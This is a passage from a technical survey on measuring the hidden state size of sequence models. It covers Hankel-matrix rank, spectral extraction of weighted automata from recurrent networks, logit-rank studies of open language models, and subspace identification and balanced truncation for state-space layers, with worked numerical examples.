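A block's rank can be lower than the full table's but not higher. The FRDN process, for example, has a linear dimension of four but only two tokens. If the futures are single tokens, the block has two columns, so its rank is at most two, however many pasts it contains. Two of the four dimensions show up only in the probabilities of longer futures. Balle and colleagues point out that some set of $r$ pasts and $r$ futures is always enough to reach the full table's rank. They also prove that cutting enough randomly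 sampled strings at random points finds a sufficient set with high probability, as long as every string has some chance of being sampled. The number of strings needed depends on the process and is larger when some states are faint.

The choice of strings also changes the singular values when the rank stays the same. These are the results for four blocks of the two-state process with a switching probability of 0.2:

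| Strings used as pasts and as futures | Largest singular value | Second | Second as a share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.500 | 0.192 | 38% |
| empty, 1 and 11 | 1.416 | 0.111 | 7.9% |
| empty and 1 | 1.270 | 0.076 | 5.9% |
| 1 and 11 | 0.527 | 0.0005 | 0.1% |

All four blocks have rank two. The pasts 0 and 1 lead to beliefs of 0.26 and 0.74 in state A, so their rows differ clearly. The pasts 1 and 11 lead to beliefs of 0.74 and 0.777, so their rows are almost proportional. Ignoring singular values below 1% of the largest would give a count of two states in the first three blocks and one in the last.

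Each row is also multiplied by the probability of its past, so a part of the state that matters only after rare pasts contributes little to the spectrum, even if it is decisive when those pasts occur.

In Balle and colleagues' experiment on real text, the estimated number of states depended heavily on the size of the block. They replaced the words of 39,832 English sentences with 12 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, and built blocks from random strings of up to four tags. For each block they chose the number of states with the lowest error on other sentences. The best number was 8 with 12 pasts and 12 futures, 12 with 50 of each, 30 with 100, and 38 with 300 or 500. The sequences were the same throughout, so most of the increase reflects the size of the block. Nor was 38 an upper limit, because the error of the standard iterative method for fitting HMMs was still falling between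 50 and 100 states. That method took about a hundred times longer to train, but its error was lower at every model size listed.

### Automata extracted from recurrent networks

Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian (2018), in *Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata*, applied the algorithm to trained networks. They used 48 artificial datasets from a competition called PAutomaC, whose organisers had generated the strings with known machines of 6 to 73 states and 4 to 23 tokens. On each dataset they trained a recurrent network with two GRU layers, then treated it as a black box. They drew random strings, cut them into pasts and futures, filled the table with the probabilities that the network gave to the combined strings, and extracted automata with 1 to 100 states. (Here $f(x)$ is the probability that a sequence consists of exactly $x$ and then stops. Balle and colleagues note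 that switching from this to the probability of beginning with $x$ does not require a larger model.)

Ayache and colleagues compared the perplexity of each network with that of its automaton. Perplexity is a standard measure of prediction error, and lower is better. The two values were close on all but two datasets, where the automaton's perplexity was about 2.7 and 1.3 times the network's. In the cases they plotted, about 25 states were enough to come close to the network. They also tried two real datasets, English verbs spelled out letter by letter and fuel readings from trucks. On the truck data the perplexity was about 1.35, against a best possible value of 1.25.

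These automata are much less useful as estimates of the number of states. Across the artificial datasets, the size with the best perplexity on test strings ranged from 2 to 100, and on three of them it was 100, the largest size tried. The best automaton had 11 states for a network trained on data from a 69-state machine, and 71 states for one trained on data from a 25-state machine. The estimate of 11 might be right, since a machine with 69 hidden states can have a much smaller linear dimension, and the network may not have learned the whole machine. But the best size also depends on the measure. When Ayache and colleagues scored how well the automaton ranked the most likely next tokens, the best size for the 69-state machine's network rose from 11 to 98. Where the error curve is nearly flat, tiny differences in error can change which size is best.

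An automaton can also differ greatly from the network even when their perplexities are close. On one dataset the automaton's perplexity was within 7% of the network's, but its score for ranking next tokens was 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement. Many automata also gave negative "probabilities" to some test strings, in one case to 41% of them. Ayache and colleagues replaced these with a tiny positive number. They argue that on the truck data the network must have given the affected strings extremely low probabilities, since the perplexity would otherwise have been enormous.

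*Extracting Weighted Automata for Approximate Minimization in Language Modelling* (Lacroce, Panangaden and Rabusseau, 2021) lists two other extraction methods. The 2019 method by Weiss and colleagues merges pasts whose next-token probabilities agree within a tolerance. The 2020 method by Okudono and colleagues combines spectral learning with regression on networks trained on data from weighted automata.

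### Why a network's rank is usually infinite

The theorem promises a finite automaton only if the table has finite rank, and a nonlinear network's table usually doesn't. Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, give a short proof for one function. Let $f$ be the number of a's in a string minus the number of b's, or zero if that is negative. With runs of a's as pasts and runs of b's as futures, the block begins

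$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & \cdots \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & \cdots \\ 2 & 1 & 0 & \cdots \\ 3 & 2 & 1 & \cdots \\ \vdots & \vdots & \vdots & \ddots \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each new row has a nonzero entry in a column where all the earlier rows have zeros, so the rank grows without limit. On these strings, though, an LSTM can compute the function with a single counter that stops at zero, so its state is one number even though the linear dimension is infinite.

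Merrill and colleagues prove this for a saturated LSTM, one whose units are pushed to their extreme values. Saturated plain recurrent networks and GRUs have finite rank because they can reach only finitely many states. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) notes that the automaton that reproduces one may still need a very large number of states.

Trained networks are rarely saturated, and smooth nonlinearities lead to infinite rank as well. Suppose a network stores one number $h$, which starts at 1 and halves each time the network reads a 1. The network predicts another 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-h})$, so runs of one, two, three and four 1s have probabilities of about 0.731, 0.455, 0.256 and 0.136. If the table had finite rank, each of these probabilities would be a fixed linear combination of the few before it, as with the factors 0.8 and −0.054 above. The probability of a run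 of $n$ 1s would then be a finite sum of exponential terms, possibly multiplied by powers of $n$. But expanding the logistic function in powers of $h$ gives infinitely many terms, proportional to $2^{-n}$, $4^{-n}$, $8^{-n}$ and so on.

The infinite rank is very hard to detect numerically. This network's block for runs of zero, one and two 1s has singular values of about 1.683, 0.093 and 0.0016, so a generalized HMM with two states would reproduce it almost perfectly.

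Without the nonlinearity, the problem disappears. Li, Precup and Rabusseau (2020), in *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, prove that weighted automata are equivalent to recurrent networks that update their state by multiplying it by a different matrix for each token. The sizes match too, so the rank of such a network is at most the number of its state variables. (State-space models extend this linear picture to continuous inputs.)

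### The best model of a given size

For a nonlinear network, it is therefore more useful to ask how well a model with $k$ states can approximate it, or how many states are needed to get within a given error. Dropping the small singular values does not fully answer this. If we keep only the largest singular value of the first block above, the entries for the string 11 become 0.38 in the corners and 0.30 in the middle. A model gives each string a single probability, so no model matches this truncated table. The regression step of the spectral algorithm still produces a model from the table, but not necessarily the best one of that size.

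Lacroce and colleagues (2021) solve this problem for a one-letter alphabet, measuring the error by the largest singular value of the difference between the two tables. Adamyan, Arov and Krein proved in 1971 that, with one letter, the smallest error a $k$-state model's table can achieve is the $(k+1)$-th largest singular value of the original table. Plain truncation to rank $k$ gives the same error, so requiring a consistent table does not increase the error.

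One of their examples can be worked out by hand. A string of even length $k$ has probability $\frac{8}{9} \cdot 3^{-k}$, and odd lengths never occur. The infinite table has two nonzero singular values, 0.9 and 0.1. The best one-state model gives the empty string a weight of 0.9 and every other string zero, with an error of exactly 0.1.

The paper extends the theorem to black boxes of unknown, possibly infinite rank. It sets the table to zero for strings longer than $n$ and finds the best $k$-state model for what remains. This adds at most twice the total probability of the longer strings to the error, so the result can come arbitrarily close to the optimum. The paper reports no experiments on trained networks, and in a one-letter language a network can only predict when the string will end. The method represents each string by its length, which works only when the alphabet has one letter.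 *Towards an AAK Theory Approach to Approximate Minimization in the Multi-Letter Case* (2022) considers larger alphabets, but the 2023 paper by Lacroce, Balle and colleagues still covers only one letter.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, describe a similar procedure for one-layer transformers. They rewrite attention as a recurrent computation, fill a Hankel matrix with its outputs, and apply the spectral algorithm. The recurrent version needs the last token's query vector from its first step, so it must restart at every position. Counting states doesn't require the recurrent version, because the Hankel matrix can be filled using only the model's outputs.

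The larger obstacle is the amount of computation required. Agarwal and colleagues use all strings up to a fixed length, and the number of strings grows exponentially with that length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, strings of up to two tokens give about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. For this reason, they have not run the procedure on real transformers. Sampling strings, as Ayache and colleagues did, makes the matrix manageable but again risks missing part of the state.

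### Independent parts multiply the rank

Even a perfect Hankel rank can be far larger than the number of dimensions a network uses. Suppose a process has two independent parts and each token combines a sub-token from each. The probability of a string is then the probability of its first sequence of sub-tokens times that of its second, and every entry of the joint table is a product of two entries:

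$$H[(u,u'),(v,v')] = H_1[u,v]\; H_2[u',v'].$$

The rank of a table of all such products is the product of the two original tables' ranks, and its singular values are the pairwise products of their singular values. For the two-state process with the strings 0 and 1, the singular values were 0.5 and 0.192. Two independent copies have four joint tokens, and the corresponding block has rank four, with singular values of 0.25, 0.096, 0.096 and 0.037.

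For the five-part process of Mess3s and Bloch Walks, the Hankel rank is therefore 243, although the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on it needed only about ten directions. A nonlinear network can store the state of each part separately and multiply the parts' contributions when it makes a prediction, which a generalized HMM can't do. The rank alone can't distinguish five three-dimensional parts from a single 243-dimensional process.

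Li and colleagues (2017) point out that squaring every entry of a rank-$k$ table can raise its rank, but a nonlinear model could compute the original function with $k$ states and square the result at the end. The squared table's rank can reach $k(k+1)/2$ (their paper puts the limit at $k^2$).

The spectrum may still reveal the parts. In an idealised case, each of the five parts has one singular value of 1 and two of 0.1. The joint table has one singular value of 1, ten of 0.1, forty of 0.01, eighty of 0.001, eighty of 0.0001 and thirty-two of 0.00001, which makes 243 in all. A cutoff between 0.1 and 0.01 would leave eleven, one more than the factored dimension. The gaps between these groups disappear if the parts differ in strength. For example, if two parts have second singular values of 0.5 and a third has one of 0.05, the product of the two larger values is 0.25. This is larger than anything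 the weak part contributes alone, so no cutoff separates single parts from combinations.

Taking the logarithm of every entry turns the products into sums, so the ranks of the parts' tables add instead of multiplying. But because the logarithm is nonlinear, a single part's table of logarithms can have infinite rank even if its original table has rank two.

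## The rank of a language model's logits over many continuations

Logarithms also remove a practical difficulty with large models, whose Hankel matrices contain probabilities of very different sizes. A string of forty tokens, each with a probability of about 0.1, has a probability of about $10^{-40}$, while a few short, common strings have probabilities close to 1 and determine nearly the whole spectrum. The logarithm of $10^{-40}$ is only about −92. Conditioning the entries on the past also keeps rows for rare pasts from shrinking towards zero.

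A language model's output layer gives every token a score, called a logit. The softmax function converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A logit is therefore the token's log-probability plus a constant that is the same for every token in a given context.

### The extended logit matrix

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built a counterpart of the Hankel matrix from these scores. They fix the shared constant by subtracting the average over the vocabulary $V$. For a context $y$ and a next token $z$, the centred logit is

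$$L(z \mid y) = \log \Pr(z \mid y) - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{z' \in V} \log \Pr(z' \mid y).$$

The extended logit matrix has a row for each history $h$ and a column for each pair of a future $f$ and a token $z$. Each entry is $L(z \mid hf)$, the centred logit of $z$ after $h$ followed by $f$.

In the two-state process with a switching probability of 0.2, the history 0 and the future 1 form the string 01. The next token is then 1 with probability 0.625 and 0 with probability 0.375. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.470 and −0.981, and their average is −0.725. Subtracting the average from each logarithm gives the two entries, 0.255 and −0.255.

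If the futures include every string up to some length, a row contains everything needed to generate text of that length after the history.

### The limit set by the output layer

If the only future is the empty string, the matrix has one row per context and one column per token. Its rank can't exceed the width of the residual stream, because the output layer computes every logit as a linear function of the final activation. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) gives this limit, which is 2,560 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model it examines. The limit also holds for untrained networks, and Golowich and colleagues cite attacks that used it to recover the width of commercial models from their outputs. The rank of single-token logits can therefore reveal the network's width but not the size of its latent state.

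The extended matrix has no such limit. Suppose a network's logits are always a multiple of one fixed pattern over the vocabulary, so that the single-token matrix has rank one. Let the multiple be 1 if the second half of the context repeats the first half, and 0 otherwise. If the same 1,000 different strings of equal length serve as both histories and futures, each history has a nonzero entry only for the future that matches it, so the extended matrix has rank 1,000. Golowich and colleagues use a more general version of this argument to show that a low single-token rank puts no useful bound on the extended rank. The output layer therefore does not explain any low rank found in the extended matrix of a real model.

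### Ranks that add

For two independent parts, taking logarithms turns the product of the parts' probabilities into a sum. Averaging over all combinations of sub-tokens averages over each part separately, so the centred logits add as well:

$$L(z, z' \mid hf) = L_1(z \mid h_1 f_1) + L_2(z' \mid h_2 f_2).$$

The joint matrix is therefore the sum of two matrices, each one part's matrix with rows and columns repeated. Repeating rows and columns doesn't change a matrix's rank, and the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks. Five parts with a logit rank of three each would have a joint logit rank of at most 15, whereas five parts with a Hankel rank of three each have a joint Hankel rank of 3^5 = 243.

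For a process that copies, the logit rank of a model can be far lower than the rank of the Hankel matrix. One such process emits ten random bits and then repeats them. Each ten-bit past allows only one ten-bit future, so the block of the Hankel matrix for these pasts and futures has 1,024 nonzero entries on its diagonal and rank 1,024. Golowich and colleagues show that a model with a logit rank of 11 can approximate this process arbitrarily closely. Its state stores the ten bits in ten coordinates and a constant in the eleventh. To repeat the fourth bit, the model multiplies the fourth coordinate by a large number and uses the result as a logit.

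The advantage depends on each part having low logit rank, and even a small HMM can have high logit rank. Also, if noise replaces whole tokens, the probabilities are no longer products, so the logits no longer split into a sum over the parts.

### Five models and ten thousand histories

Golowich and colleagues computed these matrices for five open models: OLMo-1b, OLMo-7b, Llama-1b, Gemma-1b and Mamba-1.4b. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a recurrent state, and the others are transformers. For the main experiment they drew up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia text. The histories were 50 to 200 characters long and the futures were shorter.

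A full matrix of this size would have about $10^{13}$ entries, since the vocabulary has around 100,000 tokens. The researchers therefore kept only the 50 tokens per future to which the model assigns the highest probability when the future is its only input. Keeping 200 tokens or choosing 50 at random gave similar results.

The singular values fell approximately as a power law, $\sigma_i \approx C\, i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ about 0.536 for OLMo-7b. At that rate, the thousandth value is about one fortieth of the first. In a matrix of the same size with independent random entries, the largest singular value would be only about a third larger than the smallest. Smaller blocks of the logit matrix, with as few as one sixteenth of its entries, followed a similar power law. The exponents for the other trained models lie between 0.561 and 0.573, according to the conference version of the paper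 (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2026). For OLMo-1b on scientific papers, code, mathematics and web text, the exponents ranged from 0.539 to 0.598.

An untrained OLMo-1b had an exponent of only 0.374. This difference matters because of a threshold at one half. The squared size of a matrix, meaning the sum of its squared entries, equals the sum of its squared singular values, which is proportional to

$$1 + 2^{-2\alpha} + 3^{-2\alpha} + \cdots.$$

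If $\alpha$ is above one half, this sum stays finite as the matrix grows, so a fixed number of dimensions captures any chosen share of it below 100%. If $\alpha$ is below one half, the sum grows without limit, and the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to the number of rows. By this criterion, the trained models have approximately finite rank and the untrained one doesn't.

But a drop of only 0.036 in the fitted exponent would bring OLMo-7b to the threshold. Golowich and colleagues expect the law to continue for larger sets, but they say the exponent tends to fall slightly as the sets grow.

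The choice of strings also limits the result. Each history and each future came from a different text, so nearly every context in the matrix joins unrelated passages, such as half a sentence about an airfield and a fragment about a musician. The spectrum therefore describes how much a short history still affects predictions after an unrelated passage, and gives little information about what a model retains over a long, coherent document.

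The researchers also measured how well matrices of fixed rank reproduced OLMo-1b's predictions at each checkpoint in training, using about 4,000 histories and futures. The error dropped sharply early in training and then rose slowly towards its final value. Shai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their small transformers trained on noisy tokens, where the number of directions first collapsed and then grew. A low error early in training is not necessarily a sign of learned structure, because a model that ignored the history would produce a matrix with identical rows, which has a rank of one.

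### Linear relations between histories

If a matrix with 10,000 rows has an approximate rank of a few hundred, most of its rows are approximately weighted sums of others. These relations could hold because of the histories or only because of the futures chosen. To find out, Golowich and colleagues shuffled all the tokens among the futures, making them nonsense, and computed a second matrix for OLMo-1b with the same histories.

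They took the best approximation of a given rank to each matrix and compared the column spaces. Two histories-by-futures matrices with the same column space have the same linear relations between their rows. They measured the overlap with principal angles, which are zero in every direction that two subspaces share. At ranks from 10 to 322, a large fraction of the angles had cosines close to 1. For two random 322-dimensional subspaces of a 10,000-dimensional space, even the largest cosine would be about 0.35. Most of the relations therefore hold for nonsense futures too.

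The column spaces of different trained models, including those of Mamba and the transformers, also overlapped far more than random ones. The untrained model's column space overlapped with theirs only slightly more than chance. The relations thus seem to depend more on the content of the histories than on the architecture.

Golowich and colleagues tested the relations by generating text on futures they had not used to find them. For each of 50 target prompts, they fitted weights that express the target's row as a weighted sum of the rows for 40,000 other histories. They then generated 15 tokens by applying the same weights to the logits after those histories, without running the model on the target. The prediction error, summed over the 15 positions, was 2.85. When they fitted the weights on single-token logits alone, the error was 10.79, mostly because of later tokens. When they repeated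 the test with scrambled histories and futures, the error was 4.95.

This is good evidence that the linear relations persist over continuations and that single-token logits are not enough to find them. However, each target had 40,000 weights, so the result is not evidence of a small state.

### From the rank to a state

An exact logit rank would correspond to a definite kind of model. Golowich and colleagues prove that a language model over sequences of length $T$ has a logit rank of at most $d$ for histories of every length if and only if it can be written as

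$$z_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}(B_t\, x_{t-1}), \qquad x_t = A_t^{(z_t)} x_{t-1},$$

where the state $x_t$ has $d$ entries. There is one update matrix for each token and time step, and one output matrix for each time step. The paper calls this a time-varying input-switched affine network, after a recurrent architecture that Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017.

The proof follows the same two steps as that of the Hankel rank theorem, with centred logits in place of probabilities. Centring is essential because subtracting the average of the logits is a linear operation. Ordinary log-probabilities could have a higher rank, because computing them involves subtracting the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which is not a linear operation.

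The theorem lets the matrices change with time, which can make the state look smaller. A model with a single set of matrices can reproduce the same distribution, but the paper's construction gives it a separate block of coordinates for each position, for a total of $Td$. For the copying model, which has 11 coordinates and 20 steps, this construction gives 220 coordinates.

A small state can still be hard to find. One example is a string of random bits followed by the parity of a secret subset of them, with the parity bit sometimes flipped. Only the running parity of the secret bits matters, so every matrix has at most two distinct rows and the logit rank is at most two. Yet cryptographers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can recover the secret subset from samples.

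In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) avoid this obstacle by letting the learner request the logits after any string it chooses. Their algorithm keeps a set of histories as a basis and a set of futures as tests. It predicts the logits of new strings from the basis and compares them with the model's own. Whenever the two differ, it adds the future that revealed the error as a new test and starts again. In $d$ dimensions, only about $d$ futures per time step can reveal a new direction (up to logarithmic factors), so the process ends in polynomial time with a model close to the original.

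The guarantee also covers models that only approximately have rank $d$, but only if the approximation error falls as $1/d^C$ for a sufficiently large constant $C$. For OLMo2-1b, the researchers found that the error fell as about $1/d^{0.1}$. At that rate, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many dimensions. They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The resulting model had a rank of 4,000 and produced readable if odd sentences.

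### A spectrum without a gap

These results support the claim that the logit matrices are far from random and that their rows are strongly related. But "low rank" also suggests a particular small number of dimensions, and a power law doesn't identify one. With an exponent of 0.536, the tenth singular value is about 5% larger than the eleventh, and the hundredth is about 0.5% larger than the hundred-and-first, so there is no point where signal ends and noise begins. A plot of the spectrum on ordinary axes may show an elbow, but its position will change with the number of values plotted.

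The number of dimensions needed to capture a given share of the sum of squared singular values depends strongly on the power law's exponent. The table shows how many dimensions each trained model would need if its power law continued without end. The fit leaves out the largest singular value, so the shares refer to the rest of the spectrum.

| Model | Exponent | Dimensions for half | Dimensions for 90% |
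|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b | 0.536 | 8,600 | 4 × 10¹³ |
| OLMo-1b | 0.561 | 170 | 9 × 10⁷ |
| Mamba-1.4b | 0.563 | 140 | 5 × 10⁷ |
| Gemma-1b | 0.565 | 120 | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Llama-1b | 0.573 | 65 | 4 × 10⁶ |

The exponents for OLMo-7b and Llama-1b differ by only 0.037, and OLMo-1b's exponent changed by more than that when the kind of text changed. The difference is too small to support the conclusion that OLMo-7b tracks over a hundred times as many latent states as Llama-1b.

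The estimate depends just as much on the size of the matrix. In a matrix with 10,000 rows and an exponent of 0.536, about 32 dimensions would account for half the squared Frobenius norm and about 2,600 for 90%. With a million rows and the same exponent, the figures would be about 130 and 98,000. A researcher who measured only the smaller matrix could calculate correctly and still report 32 dimensions.

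In slides for the *ReFoRM Reading Group* at Stanford, Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas (2026) conclude that a matrix of constant rank approximates OLMo-1b's logits to 99%. "Constant" means only that the rank doesn't grow with the size of the matrix. With the exponent of 0.561, capturing 99% of the squared size would take more than $10^{16}$ dimensions.

### Small prediction errors at low rank

Squared size is a poor measure of how well an approximation predicts, so Golowich and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each history and future, they applied softmax to the true logits and to the low-rank ones, and calculated

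$$\sum_z p(z) \log \frac{p(z)}{q(z)},$$

where $p$ is the model's distribution and $q$ the approximation. They then averaged over all pairs.

This error can be small at ranks far below those in the table because it gives little weight to unlikely tokens. Suppose an approximation makes one token's logit too high by 2. The divergence is about 0.43 if the token has a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.004 if the probability is 0.001. Both mistakes add 4 to the squared error. Raising all 50 retained logits equally also adds to the squared error, but it doesn't change the divergence because softmax cancels it. Another reason the error can be small is that the researchers measured the divergence on a matrix with 10,000 rows, for which the power law requires far fewer dimensions than it would if it continued indefinitely.

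The plot for OLMo-7b covers ranks from 5 to 500, on an error scale that runs from about 0.6 down to 0.1. An error of 0.1 is not negligible, because predicting heads with a probability of 71% for a fair coin gives about the same divergence. The average also covers only the 50 tokens that are likely after the future alone, without the history. If a history makes a particular name likely and that name isn't among the 50, the approximation can miss it without increasing the measured error.

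The divergence also falls roughly as a power law as the rank increases, so there is no natural rank at which to stop here either. The number of dimensions needed to keep the average error below 0.2, for example, depends on that choice of tolerance as well as on the model and the texts.

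## Subspace identification and the state that layers use

Engineers face the same choice of rank when they model a machine from recordings of what went in and what came out. Their standard tool is the linear state-space model,

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k + D u_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the input at step $k$, $y_k$ is the output and $x_k$ is the state. The matrix $A$ carries the state forward, $B$ adds the new input, $C$ reads the output from the state, and $D$ passes the current input straight to the output. The number of entries in $x_k$ is the model's order. Some neural networks for long sequences contain layers that compute exactly these equations, so the theory applies to those layers without approximation.

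### Three states, two of which reach the output

Suppose a layer multiplies its three states by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.95 at each step and adds the same input to all three. The input is white noise (independent random values) with variance 1. A state with factor $a$ then has variance $1/(1-a^2)$, so the three variances are about 5.3, 1.3 and 10.3. The output is the sum of the first two states, and the third is unused.

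All three states vary, so the span has three dimensions. PCA finds directions with 92.4%, 6.4% and 1.2% of the variance. A 95% threshold keeps two directions, which matches the number of states the output depends on, but these directions don't correspond to those states. The first component gives most weight to the third state, and the direction that PCA drops gives most weight to the first state. A 99% threshold keeps all three directions.

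To find the order, we can send in a single 1 followed by zeros and record the outputs. They are $0.9^i + 0.5^i$ for $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, or 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854 and 0.7186. This is the impulse response. Its Hankel matrix contains responses instead of string probabilities:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1.4 & 1.06 \\ 1.4 & 1.06 & 0.854 \\ 1.06 & 0.854 & 0.7186 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The third row is 1.4 times the second minus 0.45 times the first, so the rank is two. The equation $z^2 = 1.4z - 0.45$ has the solutions 0.9 and 0.5, so the response also shows how fast the two states decay. The third state doesn't appear in the response because it never affects any output. Control theory calls such a state unobservable.

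The order we find depends on which output we choose. If we treated the activations themselves as outputs, all three states would be observable and the order would be three. To leave out unused information, we need an output further downstream, such as the logits.

### From recordings to an order

Subspace identification estimates the order from ordinary recordings, without a test input. Sun, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Subspace Identification for Stochastic Systems*, describe a version for a system that random noise drives and that has no known input. It uses $N$ separate runs of equal length:

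1. Cut every run in the middle. Stack the outputs before the cut into one column and those after it into another. The columns from all runs form two matrices, $Y_p$ for the past and $Y_f$ for the future.
2. Project the future on the past, which means finding the matrix $H$ that minimises $\lVert Y_f - H Y_p \rVert^2$.
3. Compute the singular values of $H$, choose an order $n$, and keep the $n$ largest.
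4. Write the result as a product $\Gamma K$, where $\Gamma$ has $n$ columns. In theory $\Gamma$ consists of the blocks $C$, $CA$, $CA^2$ and so on, so its first block gives $C$, and $A$ is the matrix that turns each block into the next.

The method works because the past influences the future only through the state. $K$ maps past outputs to an estimate of the state, and $\Gamma$ maps that estimate to the expected future outputs, so $H$ has rank $n$, apart from a small error caused by each run's limited past.

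When a system has known inputs, its future outputs also depend on future inputs, which are unrelated to the stored state. *Non-asymptotic Error Analysis of Subspace Identification for Deterministic Systems* (Sun, 2024) describes the usual remedy, an oblique projection. This method predicts future outputs from past data and future inputs together, then keeps only the part that comes from past data. With noise-free recordings and sufficiently varied inputs, the system's order equals the number of nonzero singular values of that part.

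Real recordings are noisy and limited in length. Sun and colleagues prove that with $N$ runs, the errors in $A$ and $C$ shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their guarantee for the eigenvalues of $A$ (the decay factors in the example) is much weaker, at $N^{-1/(2n)}$ for $n$ states. With two states, making this bound ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many runs. With ten states, halving it takes about a million times as many. These are worst-case bounds, so actual errors may be smaller.

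Sun and colleagues also prove that, for systems whose eigenvalues are real and lie between −1 and 1, the number of runs needed for a fixed accuracy grows faster than any polynomial in $n/m$, the ratio of states to outputs. Many decaying responses in such systems look nearly alike, so the smallest singular value of $H$ becomes tiny. They found the same difficulty with noise-free data, where rounding errors are the only disturbance. A language model has an advantage here because it outputs thousands of logits per step, although those logits are far from independent.

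Sun and colleagues assume that the order is known, so none of this helps a researcher choose it. The three-by-three matrix above has singular values of about 3.64, 0.139 and 0. If every entry were wrong by 0.05, the error matrix would have a singular value of 0.15, which can hide the second state. Longer recordings help because, as the matrix grows, the two nonzero values rise towards 5.98 and 0.62, and the second increases from 4% to 10% of the first. But the regression must then estimate more coefficients from the same number of runs.

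Mesquita (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Subspace Identification for Small Data Sets*, writes that researchers usually pick the order by ad hoc rules or inspection of the singular values, even though the results are very sensitive to this choice. Formal thresholds such as the Gavish–Donoho cut assume very large matrices and noise of equal strength in every direction, and Mesquita warns that the first assumption may be far from adequate for small data sets. The second holds only if one multiplies $H$ by suitable weight matrices before computing its singular values. Standard versions of the method use different weights. With exact data, these all give the same rank but different spectra, so two researchers could see the elbow in different places.

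### Nonlinear networks, correlated inputs and coloured noise

A language model's logits are not a linear function of its input tokens, so a linear method can miss its state completely. One example is a process that repeatedly emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or. Any two of its bits are statistically independent, so a linear regression of future bits on past bits finds no dependence, and subspace identification estimates an order of zero. Yet the transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on this process represented 36 distinct beliefs. Replacing single bits with indicators for whole strings would recover the missing state, but the data matrix would grow exponentially with string length, as the Hankel matrix of string probabilities does.

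A linear method can also count too many states, for the same reason that a nonlinear network's Hankel matrix usually has infinite rank. If a network stores one number $h$ that halves at every step and outputs $h + h^2$, a linear model needs two states to reproduce that output.

When inputs are correlated, the estimated order can include states that belong to the data. Suppose we record only the outputs of the three-state layer, and each input is 0.8 times the previous input plus white noise. The outputs then contain a third decay factor, 0.8, and the method gives an order of three instead of two. Text is full of such correlations, so analyzing outputs alone mixes the network's memory with regularities in the text.

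Recording the inputs as well separates the two, but only if the inputs vary enough. The formal condition, persistent excitation, requires the rows of the stacked inputs to be linearly independent. A constant input violates this condition. The usual one-hot code, which represents each token as a vector with a single 1, also violates it because the entries sum to one at every step. Dropping one entry from each vector removes that dependence. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of ten steps, the stack still has about half a million rows, and the method needs at least as many columns of data.

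Limited inputs can also change the correct number of states. *Discrete History Operators* (Zhou, Gao and Li, 2026) shows that the smallest state that preserves a given set of future outputs depends on which histories can occur. If the three-state layer starts from zero and always receives the same constant, that constant determines all three states at each step, so one number is enough. An order measured on one kind of text may therefore be too small for another.

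Noise causes a similar problem if it is coloured, meaning that its values depend on earlier ones. A linear model needs extra states to represent that dependence. Mesquita notes that the regression errors are at best approximately white even if the underlying noise is white, because overlapping stretches of a recording share the same noise values. In a deterministic network, the part of the behaviour that a linear model cannot fit acts as the noise. It is almost certainly coloured, because it depends on past tokens.

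### Hankel singular values and balanced truncation

For a layer that is truly linear, we can compute the order from the weights without any recordings. The calculation uses two matrices called Gramians:

$$P = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} A^k B B^{\top} (A^{\top})^k, \qquad Q = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (A^{\top})^k C^{\top} C A^k.$$

*Model Compression Method for S4 with Diagonal State Space Layers* (Ezoe and Sato, 2024) explains the Gramians $P$ and $Q$ in terms of energy, the sum of squares of a signal. Driving the layer from rest to a state $x$ takes an input energy of at least $x^{\top} P^{-1} x$. If the layer starts in state $x$ and receives no input, its outputs have an energy of $x^{\top} Q x$. When the input is white noise of variance 1, $P$ is the covariance matrix of the states, which is what PCA uses. $Q$ measures how much each state direction affects the output, which PCA does not take into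 account.

The Hankel singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $PQ$. Unlike the eigenvalues in PCA, they don't depend on the scale of each state, because rescaling a state changes $P$ and $Q$ in opposite ways. In the three-state example they are 5.98, 0.62 and 0, and the singular values of the Hankel matrix approach these values as the matrix grows.

Balanced truncation uses them to shrink a layer. It changes coordinates so that $P$ and $Q$ become the same diagonal matrix, with the Hankel singular values on the diagonal, and then deletes the coordinates with the smallest values. If $r$ states remain out of $n$, the output error satisfies

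$$\lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert \le 2\,\lVert u \rVert \sum_{i=r+1}^{n} \sigma_i,$$

as Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025), in *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, explain. Keeping one state in the example changes the impulse response from 2, 1.4, 1.06, 0.854 to about 1.68, 1.42, 1.20, 1.02. The bound limits the error to 1.24 times the size of the input. For a long constant input of 1, the original output settles at 12 and the reduced one at 10.96, a difference of 1.04.

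The bound applies to one layer. In a network, the error passes through nonlinear functions and later layers, which can amplify it.

### How far trained layers shrink

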